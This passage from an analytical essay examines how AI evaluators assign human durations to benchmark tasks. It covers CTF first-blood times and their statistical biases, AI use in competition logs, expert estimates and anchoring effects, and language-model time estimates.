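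Team size varies too. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that many of the top human teams in the March 2025 contest had five members, but a team of two came second. A large team can work on one challenge together or divide the challenges among its members. If it divides them, each member starts a challenge immediately and works on it alone, so the recorded time is close to one specialist's working time. This is the best case for an evaluator, and it is most likely when a competition has about as many challenges as a strong team has members. When there are more challenges than that, it is more likely that some will wait until a member is free.

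### The fastest of many

Even if every solver works alone and starts immediately, the first-blood time is shorter than a typical solver's time because it is the fastest of many solve times. We can calculate the difference.

Let F(t) be the proportion of solvers who would finish within time t. If n solvers work independently, the probability that none of them has finished by t is (1 − F(t))^n. The median first blood is the time at which this probability equals one half, so

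F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

With 10 solvers, F(t) is 0.067, so the first blood tends to come when only 6.7% of solvers would have finished. If times are log-normal, this point lies 1.50 standard deviations below the median on the logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of time is 0.7, the first blood comes at exp(−0.7 × 1.50), or about 0.35, of the median time. With 100 solvers, F(t) is 0.0069, the point lies 2.46 standard deviations below the median, and the first blood comes at about 0.18 of the median time.

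A standard deviation of 0.7 is slightly less than the 0.78 that METR measured among its baseliners. Competitions probably have a wider spread, since students and professionals often enter the same event. The next table gives the factor that converts a first-blood time to the median time.

| Standard deviation of log time | 10 solvers | 100 solvers | 1,000 solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
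| 0.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 12 | 24 |

The number of solvers is hard to determine. For the March 2025 contest, Hack The Box counts 403 human teams but describes only about 150 as active, while Anthropic counts 161 teams, including the AI ones. None of these figures counts only the teams that seriously tried a particular challenge. But with a standard deviation of 0.7, using 403 solvers instead of 150 changes the factor by only a quarter. The standard deviation matters more, and it can't be estimated from a log that contains only first bloods.

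The calculation also assumes that solvers are independent, although competitors who learned from the same solutions will often see or miss the same trick. It assumes that a log-normal curve fits even the extreme fast end, where the fastest of 1,000 solvers lies. Reading the description, downloading the files and submitting a flag takes some minimum time, so the real curve must depart from a log-normal somewhere, and a two-minute first blood may be close to that point. Finally, the factor recovers the median for the people who entered the competition. They may be slower than working professionals, many of whom have no reason to enter, or faster, because they practice this type of puzzle and keep code ready for it.

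Late starts have the opposite effect, because they lengthen the logged time. Suppose a challenge has a median solo time of one hour and 100 solvers, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If all the solvers begin at once, the first blood comes after about 11 minutes. If they all spend the first 50 minutes on easier challenges, it comes after 61 minutes, which happens to be almost exactly the median. If they begin after three hours, the logged time is 3 hours and 11 minutes, more than three times the median. The same 50-minute delay makes little difference for a challenge with a median of ten hours. Its first blood would move from about 1 hour and 47 minutes to 2 hours and 37 minutes, still only about a quarter of the median.

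So no single correction factor can fit all challenges. In the 7.5-hour example, if nobody started the challenge for 6.5 hours and the fastest of 10 people then solved it in an hour, the median person needs about 2.9 hours. If instead 100 teams of four worked on it from the start and the fastest took 7.5 hours, the median team needs about 168 person-hours. These are extreme cases, but an evaluator with only the first-blood time can't rule them out.

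Easy challenges usually attract more solvers than hard ones, so first-blood times exaggerate the ratios between task durations, which a constant error would leave intact. Suppose 1,000 people try an easy challenge with a median time of 30 minutes and 10 people try a hard one with a median of ten hours. With a standard deviation of 0.7 and no delays, the first bloods would come at about 3 minutes and 3.5 hours. The hard challenge takes a typical solver 20 times as long as the easy one, but its first blood takes about 66 times as long. This effect may explain part of the 747-fold range in Cybench, and delays on the hard challenges would widen the range further.

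### The case for using them anyway

First bloods have advantages that paid baselines lack. The first team to solve a challenge gains reputation and often extra points or a prize, so there is no equivalent of the METR baseliner who gives up on a long task to earn a bonus on another. The flag proves that the team succeeded. Competitors are often among the best in the field, and a benchmark designer could hardly afford to hire them for a day each. First bloods can also cover longer tasks, and the longest time in Cybench is three times METR's eight-hour limit on paid attempts.

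First-blood times are also less noisy than single baselines. In the model above, with 100 solvers who start together, the natural logarithm of the first-blood time has a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the time of one randomly chosen person. If the organizers reran the competition with new entrants, the first-blood time would typically change by about a third, while a single baseline could easily change by a factor of two. First-blood times are therefore fairly repeatable, but they measure how long the fastest solver takes rather than a typical person. They can still rank challenges well if the challenges come from the same competition, attracted similar numbers of solvers and opened at the same time.

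An evaluator who has the full log can do better than use the first-blood time alone. Hack The Box's leaderboard gave the time of every solve by every team, so an evaluator could see how widely the times spread and use the tenth or median solve as a check, although the delay and the number of people behind each solve are still unknown.

The full log is often unavailable, and even the first-blood times may be lost. HKCert had no automatic record, so Zhang and colleagues reconstructed its two times from chat messages. It is also easy to use the wrong start time without noticing. SekaiCTF released its challenges in several waves, so counting from the start of the competition would add hours to the times for the later ones. Many old challenges also no longer run. Zhang and colleagues chose their competitions partly by how many challenges still worked and how good the published solutions were,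 and they added a solution script for every challenge to prove it could be solved. The challenges with usable times and working files may not be typical of the rest.

A challenge that nobody solved has no first-blood time. Even in a 48-hour competition, perhaps nobody spent more than three hours on it, so it resembles a censored attempt of unknown length. Assigning it 48 hours would be arbitrary, but leaving out unsolved challenges removes the hardest ones from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues needed a time for every challenge, so Cybench has no unsolved ones.

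Errors in these times also affect work beyond Cybench, because other researchers have used first-blood times to anchor estimates for tasks without logs and have compared durations inferred from models' results with Cybench's times.

### AI in the logs

A first-blood time can serve as a human duration only if people did the work. Competitors began using language models well before most of the logs that evaluators would now want were recorded. At least 26 of Cybench's 40 challenges come from competitions held after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *The CTF scene is dead*, GPT-4 could already solve many medium-difficulty challenges from one prompt, and a player could paste in a cryptography problem and have a solution ten minutes later, but hard challenges were mostly unaffected. In Cybench, the models of 2024 solved no challenge with a first-blood time above 11 minutes without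 hints, so they probably didn't shorten the longer times by much, though a skilled player could have saved some time with a model's help.

By March 2025, AI agents could match good human teams on some sets of challenges without human help. That month, Hack The Box and Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, ran a 48-hour contest in which eight AI teams competed with human teams on 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. Hack The Box reports that five of the AI teams solved 19 challenges, often within minutes of the first human solve. Anthropic found that Claude, adjusted for its late start, kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Part of this speed came from running several copies of Claude on different challenges at the same time.

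In April 2025, Claude still solved nothing at two of the most difficult competitions, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's competition. At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb in June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more in the next two days. An evaluator using a log from the first half of 2025 therefore had more reason to distrust the short times than the long ones.

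The gap in speed between teams with and without AI was wide by November 2025, when Hack The Box held its NeuroGrid competition. For the 72-hour event, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 teams of AI agents registered to attempt 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times faster, while the strongest human team solved all 36 and the strongest AI team solved 32. NeuroGrid's log separates the two groups, so an evaluator can extract human times from it, provided that the human-only teams followed the rules. The log of an ordinary open competition would mix the groups, and a team with AI would take first blood on most challenges.

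Players describe open competitions in 2026 as this kind of mixture. *The CTF scene is dead* dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, after which it became easy to write a program that starts an agent on every challenge as soon as the competition opens. A team could let it run for an hour before looking at whatever was left. Organizers who ask players not to use language models can't enforce the rule online, and many players ignore it. The security firm OtterSec similarly complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that competitions now reward players for giving a challenge to a language model rather than attempting it by hand.

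Agents of this kind shorten first-blood times in two ways. They may solve a challenge faster than a person would, and they remove the delay before anyone starts, since every challenge has a solver from the first minute. A drop in first-blood times between 2024 and 2026 therefore doesn't measure how much faster AI does the work, because some of the drop may come from challenges no longer waiting for a solver.

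First-solve times on hard challenges have fallen sharply in picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analyzed six years of its records. The yearly median time to first solve on these challenges ranged from 40 to 340 minutes between 2021 and 2025, then fell to 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2026, and the share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to above 18%.

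Kearns and colleagues didn't observe which tools people used on individual solves, so they infer AI's role from the timing and size of the change. The challenges also differ from year to year. But better students or easier puzzles alone can't easily explain an eightfold fall in the median within one year, after two years at around 40 minutes. The 2026 logs also contain automated port scans and streams of wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type.

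Krell's analysis of Hack The Box covers a longer period and shows a gentler decline. He took the times from the solutions that a writer known as 0xdf publishes for the platform's machines, and compared machines released before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those released from then until October 2025.

| Difficulty | Median root blood before | Median root blood after | Change | Machines before / after |
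|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54.8 min | 28.9 min | −47% | 81 / 43 |
| Medium | 106.0 min | 72.5 min | −32% | 96 / 47 |
| Hard | 261.1 min | 191.1 min | −27% | 66 / 32 |
| Insane | 926.6 min | 302.5 min | −67% | 43 / 15 |

Over the whole period, root first-blood times fell by 16.5% a year, though release date explains only 12% of the variation in log time. Krell argues that AI best explains the pattern, but acknowledges that his data show a correlation and can't establish how anyone solved a machine.

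Krell's case that AI explains the drops is weaker than their size suggests, because times were already falling before 2022. A steady decline of 16.5% a year would cut times by a little over half between the midpoints of the two periods, and three of the four tiers fell by less than that. His significance tests compare the two periods, so they would detect a steady decline as readily as a sudden change. He describes the decline as visibly steeper after 2022 but doesn't report a test of whether the slope changed.

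A growing number of players could also have caused the decline. Krell rejects this explanation because growth should affect all tiers equally, and he finds that the drop increases with difficulty. The medians don't show this pattern, since easy machines sped up more than medium or hard ones and the Insane figure rests on 15 recent machines. Growth also doesn't have to affect all tiers equally. In the fastest-of-many model, going from 100 to 1,000 solvers cuts the first-blood time by about 40% when the standard deviation is 0.7 and by about 52% when it is 1.0. If times vary more on the hardest machines, growth alone would shorten their first-blood times the most. AI may well have contributed, particularly toward the end of the period, but Krell's data can't separate its effect from the effects of more players and better tools.

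The effect of the decline on durations matters more to an evaluator than its cause. If hard challenges at picoCTF were about as difficult in 2026 as in 2025, a benchmark built from the 2026 log would give them an eighth of the duration that the 2025 log would. A model that solved the same challenges would have a time horizon an eighth as long, and that horizon would partly compare the model with other AI systems rather than with people. The error would grow as competitors adopted better models.

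Krell proposes that platforms add a button for players to report using AI on a solve. Even incomplete reports would be better than the current logs, but a team that has broken a rule against AI has no reason to report it. He thinks only supervised events, where organizers can see the competitors' screens, can reliably keep AI out.

A log from 2019 contains human times, but the solutions to its challenges have been public for years, and models may have seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions for this reason. Few models have seen the challenges from a 2026 competition, but the times in its log may come from agents. An evaluator who needs both unseen challenges and human times can therefore no longer rely on an open competition, and has to run a supervised one or pay people to attempt the challenges.

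## Asking experts to estimate durations

If nobody has timed a task and no usable competition log covers it, an evaluator can ask a specialist how long it would take. Estimating takes minutes, while timing people on a long task can take days. A specialist can also estimate a task that nobody has finished. METR uses estimates for tasks without usable timings, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them for most of its cyber suite.

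### Single numbers and bands

The simplest estimate is a single number. Kwa and colleagues gave one to each of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful baseline, based on the length of test runs that hadn't followed the strict timing conditions and the times baseliners took to complete similar tasks. An estimate like this is based on more evidence than the opinion of someone who has only read the task description, but both can have the same label in a dataset.

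An expert who can't say whether a task takes 20 minutes or 40 may still be confident that it takes less than an hour. SWE-bench Verified therefore uses four broad time bands. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers experienced in Python reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and that three of them labeled each problem. They mainly flagged unclear descriptions and unfair tests, but they also estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it. According to Kwa and colleagues, that developer was an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

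OpenAI tested and trained the annotators on 50 problems that its own engineers had labeled. The annotators weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to familiarize themselves with each one. When they disagreed about a problem's flaws, OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it combined the three time estimates. It does say that the estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution, and that a typical engineer would sometimes fail. The bands therefore leave out failed attempts, as METR's durations do.

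To fit a time horizon, an evaluator has to turn each band into a single number. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the band's two ends.

| Band | Tasks (of 500) | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 30 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 2 hours |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 8 hours |

If the annotators chose the right band, the values for the two middle bands are wrong by at most a factor of two. The outer bands each lack an end, so Kwa and colleagues had to supply one. They chose 16 hours as the top of the longest band, which hardly matters because that band contains only three tasks. The value of 3.9 minutes for the shortest band implies that they used one minute as its bottom. The annotations give no reason to prefer one minute to five, but using five would have raised the value to 8.7 minutes and more than doubled the durations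 of 39% of the tasks.

### Adding up steps

An expert can also break a long task into steps, estimate each step and add up the results. A cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, suits this method because an attack proceeds in stages. AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an estimate of 20 human hours for the whole attack, but doesn't give times for individual steps or explain how AISI arrived at the total.

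Twenty hours is an average of 37.5 minutes per step. An expert who thought the average step took 25 minutes would estimate about 13 hours, and one who thought it took 50 minutes would estimate about 27. It is hard to tell from a description whether a step takes 25 minutes or 50, so two competent people could easily give totals that differ by a factor of two.

Errors on individual steps partly cancel if they are independent. With 32 steps of equal length and an independent error of 50% on each, the error in the total is 50% divided by √32, or about 9%. But if the expert pictures someone faster than the reference person, and so underestimates all 32 steps by the same percentage, the total is too low by that percentage too. A list of steps also describes only the successful route. Someone who doesn't know the network will spend time on routes that lead nowhere, and an expert who adds up the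 listed steps can easily forget to include that time.

AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. One task can't determine a time horizon, so these results don't show that the model has a horizon of 20 hours. Converting the steps completed into hours of progress would require a duration for each step. AISI leaves its two cyber ranges out of its time horizons, so an error in the 20-hour figure doesn't affect those horizons.

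### One rule for a whole benchmark

When METR compared horizons across fields in July 2025, it needed durations for thousands of tasks, many of which nobody had timed. It used a separate rule for each benchmark, some based on recorded times and others little more than guesses.

| Benchmark | Rule for the duration |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard, with a spread from half to double |
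| Mock AIME (school mathematics exam) | A share of the exam's 180 minutes, with the longest question taking five times as long as the shortest |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | One researcher's own times on a sample from each of five difficulty levels |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Mean of two experts' time annotations |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | Length of a recorded demonstration |
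| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Distance driven, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

METR then divided some of these durations by people's success rates, as described earlier, which can give odd results. Spreading the exam's 180 minutes over its 15 questions gives about 5 minutes for the shortest question and about 24 for the last, which is the longest. Dividing 24 minutes by the assumed success rate of 10% gives about four hours for the last question alone, which is longer than the three-hour exam.

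The times for LiveCodeBench are roughly what Thomas Kwa needed for similar puzzles while preparing for job interviews. METR isn't particularly confident in them, and its own results give a reason to doubt them. Models' success falls much more steeply with duration on LiveCodeBench than on METR's software tasks. The slopes would match if hard puzzles took 40 times as long as easy ones, but under the rule they take five times as long. METR thinks a factor of 40 is unlikely and suspects that hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length.

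The rule for Video-MME had a more basic flaw. A video's length is a poor guide to how long a question takes a person, because they can skip to the relevant part. It is also a poor guide to how hard the question is for a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from these figures that the model's success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, and left Video-MME out of its main comparison.

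An evaluator can test any set of estimates without timing anyone, by checking whether models succeed less often on tasks with longer estimates. But estimates that pass this test can still be wrong. If an expert's estimates are all twice the true durations, they predict models' success exactly as well as the true durations would.

### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI is the main example of an evaluator that publishes a trend based largely on estimates. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and asked experts to estimate the rest. It acknowledges that the estimates could be too high or too low, but still prefers human times to other measures of difficulty, which it considers less objective.

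AISI reports horizons at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

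Both models had nearly reached the limit of the suite. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. When a model doesn't fail even the longest tasks, the evaluator can't see where its success begins to fall, so the upper ends of these models' error bars are very high. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. AISI uses the limit and a simple scaffold so that it can compare horizons over time, and accepts that both understate what models can do.

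AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. It warns that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, and that a larger set of long tasks could raise or lower the horizons. Its error bars come from 1,000 resamples of the tasks and runs. Resampling changes which tasks are included but not how long each task is assumed to take, so the error bars don't include the uncertainty in the experts' estimates.

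AISI also recalculated its doubling time leaving out each of the models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For METR's software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This agreement supports the trend in both fields, but it isn't evidence that either set of durations is accurate, because a constant error in the durations wouldn't change the doubling time.

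AISI could check how accurate the estimates are by using the timed third of the suite. It could ask experts who haven't seen the timings to estimate how long those tasks take, then compare their answers with the recorded times. Its post doesn't report such a comparison.

### How close estimates come to recorded times

METR has made one small comparison of estimated and actual times for SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners do four tasks from the under-15-minute band. The tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one fell within the band. The geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes they had assigned to the band. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours, close to the assigned two hours.

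The annotators' estimates for the short tasks may have been accurate for the people they were asked about, engineers who had spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners were new to it, and an accurate estimate for one group can be wrong for a benchmark that uses another. The difference between assigned and measured times was about 29 minutes for the short tasks and 12 minutes for the long ones. As with the contractors who worked on METR's repository, this looks more like a fixed amount of time for learning the code than a constant ratio, though six tasks are too few to be sure.

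The mismatch affects the trend because it is much larger for short tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks. The horizons of o1, a stronger model, were proportionally much closer, at 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the low durations in the shortest band partly explain the faster doubling.

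A METR trial provides much more data on individual estimates. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made developers faster. Sixteen developers chose 246 real issues from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each issue, they forecast how long it would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI, and they recorded how long the work took, two hours on average.

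The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for issues without AI and 0.64 for issues with it, so the forecasts accounted for 35 to 41% of the variation in times. In one example from Becker and colleagues, a developer expected to need an hour without AI to fix a bug in a program that splits text into sentences, and fixed it in 24 minutes.

These developers were predicting their own work on code they knew well, which should be easier than predicting how long a stranger would take. But Becker and colleagues had asked for issues of two hours or less, and a narrow range of lengths makes forecasts look worse. Suppose each forecast equals the true value plus an independent error. If the true values have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, the correlation is

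r = s / √(s² + e²)

A correlation of 0.6 means that e is 1.33 times s. If the tasks varied four times as much and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be 0.95. A suite whose tasks run from minutes to days can therefore have a high correlation between estimates and timings even if many estimates are wrong by a factor of two or more.

The developers were much worse at predicting the effect of AI. They expected it to shorten the work by 24%, but it lengthened the work by 19%. After the study, they still believed it had shortened the work by 20%. Thirty-four economists predicted an average reduction of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones, but the pattern of errors is relevant to any panel of experts. The developers ranked the issues reasonably well by length but shared a false belief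 that AI would speed up the work.

Estimates in commercial software development are usually too low, and projects use 30 to 40% more effort than estimated on average. Part of this overrun comes from competitive bidding, because a company that underestimates a job is more likely to win it. Benchmark estimators have no such incentive, so evaluators can't simply add 30 to 40% to benchmark estimates.

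### The anchoring effect

Seeing a number just before estimating also pulls an expert's estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect.

Erik Løhre, a psychologist at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, showed in experiments with 381 professional software developers that mentioning a number beforehand can shift their estimates even when they don't believe it. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes the experiments. In one, developers estimated the work needed for a searchable library system on the web. A group first asked whether it would take less than ten hours estimated 30 hours, while a group that saw no number estimated about 60. In another, the job was a web application that displayed information on maps. Developers first asked about the chance that it would take less than 1,000 hours nearly all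 agreed that it would, but then estimated 160 hours on average, four times the 40 hours estimated by the group without a number.

*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, 2018) tested whether training helps. Some of the 410 developers, who came from 15 companies in seven countries, had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases in judgment, including anchoring. The researchers randomly assigned each developer to be asked either whether they had written more than one line of code per hour on their last project, or whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated how many lines they had written per hour. The comparison below excludes three countries where estimates were unusually high or low, leaving 272 people.

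| | Mean after "fewer than 200?" | Mean after "more than 1?" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 93 lines per hour | 19 lines per hour | 4.8 |
| Workshop | 38 lines per hour | 13 lines per hour | 2.9 |

At these rates, a 1,000-line program would take 11 hours according to the untrained developers who saw the high number and 52 hours according to those who saw the low one. They were describing work they had already done, which should be easier to judge than a task they had only read about.

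The workshop seems to have reduced the effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for anchoring itself. Shepperd and colleagues randomly assigned developers to the two questions but not to the workshop. Most of the developers who had no workshop came from an earlier series of experiments, and the two groups had a different mix of companies and countries. The developers also made their estimates immediately after the workshop, so nobody knows how long any benefit lasts.

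Warnings do little to prevent anchoring. In one study that Shepperd and colleagues review, a client admitted to having no experience with software, guessed that a project would take two months and asked for a better estimate. The guess still strongly affected the developers' answers. In another, professionals whose estimates had shifted toward a customer's expectation said it had influenced them only slightly or not at all. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a site that reviews software research, reports that Jørgensen and Grimstad compared several countries in Eastern Europe and Asia and found biased estimates in all of them.

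These experiments used extreme numbers, and the developers faced no consequences for a bad estimate. The effect may be smaller when an expert studies a benchmark task carefully and the number is more plausible. But a plausible number could do more harm, because the expert has less reason to question it.

The wording of a question can also shift estimates. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-Based Effort Estimation*, found that professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much of a job they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours the job needed. *The Effect of the Time Unit on Software Development Effort Estimates* (2015) argues that people give higher estimates in workdays than in work-hours. An evaluator who asks for minutes on short tasks and days on long ones might therefore get estimates for the long tasks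 that are too high relative to the short ones.

### Getting better estimates

The most reliable way to prevent anchoring is to hide other numbers from experts until they have written down their own estimates. For a hacking task, these numbers include the points organizers assigned, the first-blood time, a model's running time and other experts' estimates. An expert who needs one of these as evidence can look at it after making a first estimate and record any revision separately, so the evaluator can see how much the new information changed the estimate.

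Independent first estimates also make it worthwhile to ask several people. Suppose three experts separately estimate 2, 3 and 8 hours. Their geometric mean is 3.6 hours, and the evaluator can tell from the wide spread that the task is hard to judge. If the other two had first heard the estimate of 2 hours, the answers might have been 2, 2.5 and 3 hours. The geometric mean would be about 2.5 hours, and it would look more reliable because the answers agree closely, even though it is based on one person's opinion.

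As with baseliners' times, averaging doesn't remove errors that the experts share. The evaluator should therefore tell them which reference person to picture and what the time includes. All the experts should also answer the same question in the same unit.

Asking for a range, such as the times within which a quarter and three quarters of qualified people would finish, makes experts consider what could go wrong. It also identifies the tasks most worth timing. But software professionals tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a stated range as a measured error bar. A range also doesn't prevent anchoring, since a number seen beforehand can shift both ends. According to research that Shepperd and colleagues cite, asking experts why a number they have seen might be wrong reduces anchoring somewhat but doesn't remove it.

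Feedback can reveal errors that experts share. An evaluator can have experts estimate several timed tasks, show them the recorded times, and then ask about the untimed tasks. An expert whose estimates were half the recorded times on nine tasks out of ten has a good reason to raise the next ones. Experience with the work does not replace this feedback. The developers in METR's trial finished 246 issues and still wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. OpenAI gave its annotators detailed feedback, but the feedback compared their labels with those of OpenAI's own engineers, and nobody had timed the fixes.

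Experts who see a recorded time before making their own estimate may shift the estimate toward it. Jørgensen reports in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort* that judging one task against another can also bias people's sense of how similar the tasks are and make their estimates too optimistic. Using several timed tasks of different lengths should make the result less dependent on any one comparison.

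Feedback can help experts estimate long tasks only if some of the timed tasks are long too. An expert who learns to allow 30 extra minutes for reading unfamiliar code will estimate short tasks better, but that lesson will help little with a two-day task. METR and AISI both have few timings for tasks of eight hours or more, so neither can give experts much feedback on their estimates for tasks of that length.

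## Estimating durations with language models or from model results

An expert who spends only five minutes on each task needs more than 80 hours to estimate a thousand of them. Language models are much faster. Evaluators can ask a model how long a task would take a person, or they can run many models on the task and infer its duration from which ones succeed. Both methods still require human timings, some to set the scale and others to check the estimates.

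### Asking a model for a time

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with recorded times for 1,000 tickets (requests for fixes or features) from open-source software projects. The model had only each ticket's title and description, while the projects' developers had made their own estimates with knowledge of the code and of how long similar tickets had taken.

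On the logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates correlated with the recorded times at 0.46, accounting for about 21% of the variation, and the developers' estimates at 0.67, accounting for about 45%. The gap was smaller for rank correlation, which considers only the order of the tickets: 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Claude could order the tickets almost as well as people who knew the code, but was worse at judging how much longer one ticket would take than another.

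Claude's estimates were too long for short tickets and too short for long ones. Some of this compression toward the average is unavoidable when a description contains little information, because the safest guess is then close to the average. If an estimator minimizes squared error on the log scale and its estimates have a correlation of r with the true times, a tenfold difference in true time becomes, on average, a difference of 10^(r²) in its estimates. With r at 0.46, that is a factor of only 1.6. Durations compressed like this would make models' progress look slower than it is, because the gap between short and long tasks would look much smaller.

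Anthropic also varied the wording of its prompt on 1,800 conversations and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the resulting estimates. But the model's estimates agree far better with each other than with recorded times, so getting similar answers to differently worded prompts is only weak evidence that the answers are right.

In February, METR (2026) reported results for a different kind of estimate. GPT-5 read condensed transcripts of seven METR staff members' sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates made by the staff. They were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's estimates, and mostly longer.

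| Estimator | Information available | Compared with | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project developers | Full knowledge of the code | Recorded times | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Title and description | Recorded times | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten timed examples | Title and description | Recorded times | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | Summary of the session and the finished code | 34 human estimates | 0.83 |

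The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because nobody had timed the work without AI. It shows that GPT-5 agreed with METR's staff, who may have been wrong, as the developers in METR's productivity trial were about the effect of AI. GPT-5 also had the finished code, which is much more informative than a ticket. A benchmark designer could give the model a reference solution in the same way. Epoch AI used METR's method with code changes and metadata instead of full transcripts, and warned that METR's validation didn't transfer directly to Epoch AI's numbers.

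METR's prompt specified an engineer with full context, but METR's time horizons are based on how long a newcomer would take. On small issues in METR's own repository, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so even an accurate estimate from this prompt could be far too short for a time horizon. Evaluators have to describe the person whose time is being estimated as carefully to a model as they would to a human expert.

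However, describing a person in the prompt may not be enough to make a model imitate someone who knows less than it does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had already answered. The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the students' results was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and GPT-5 reached only 0.34. When the models were asked to answer as a weak student would, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

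The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with the students' results, so averaging over several models would leave much of the error. Combining ratings still helped somewhat, as GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47 when Li and colleagues combined its ratings under several descriptions of the student. These results are about how many students fail a question rather than how long a professional takes on a task, but an evaluator who asks a model to picture a newcomer relies on the same ability.

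Anthropic later related Claude's success in real use to estimated task length. The Decoder reports that Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of API requests for tasks under an hour and about 45% for tasks over five hours, with success falling to 50% at an estimated 3.5 hours. In conversations on Claude.ai, the 50% point was around 19 hours. Neither figure is comparable with METR's horizons, since users choose what to ask for and can correct Claude during a conversation. Success also falls so slowly with task length that an error of a few percentage points in the success rate would move the 50% point by hours.

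### Using timed examples to guide and check the model

An evaluator who already has some human times can put them in the prompt as examples. Ten examples made little difference in Anthropic's test. They raised the log correlation from 0.46 to 0.48 but lowered the rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.39.

An evaluator can also use human times to measure how wrong the model's estimates are, for example with the mean absolute log ratio. This is the average, across tasks, of the absolute value of the natural logarithm of estimated time divided by human time. For a 20-minute task, estimates of 10 and 40 minutes are equally wrong, because both give 0.69. An average of 0.69 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of two.

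Because the measure ignores the sign, it can't distinguish estimates that are always twice as long as they should be from estimates that are wrong in both directions. Halving every estimate would correct the first error, but no single factor would correct the second. A Gaussian error model separates the two by treating the log ratio as a draw from a normal distribution, whose mean is the bias and whose standard deviation is the scatter.

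If the errors are normally distributed with no bias, their mean absolute value is about 0.80 times their standard deviation, so an average error of 0.69 implies a standard deviation of 0.87. About 80% of estimates would then be within a factor of three of the human time. By comparison, METR found that 80% of its own researchers' and experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true duration.

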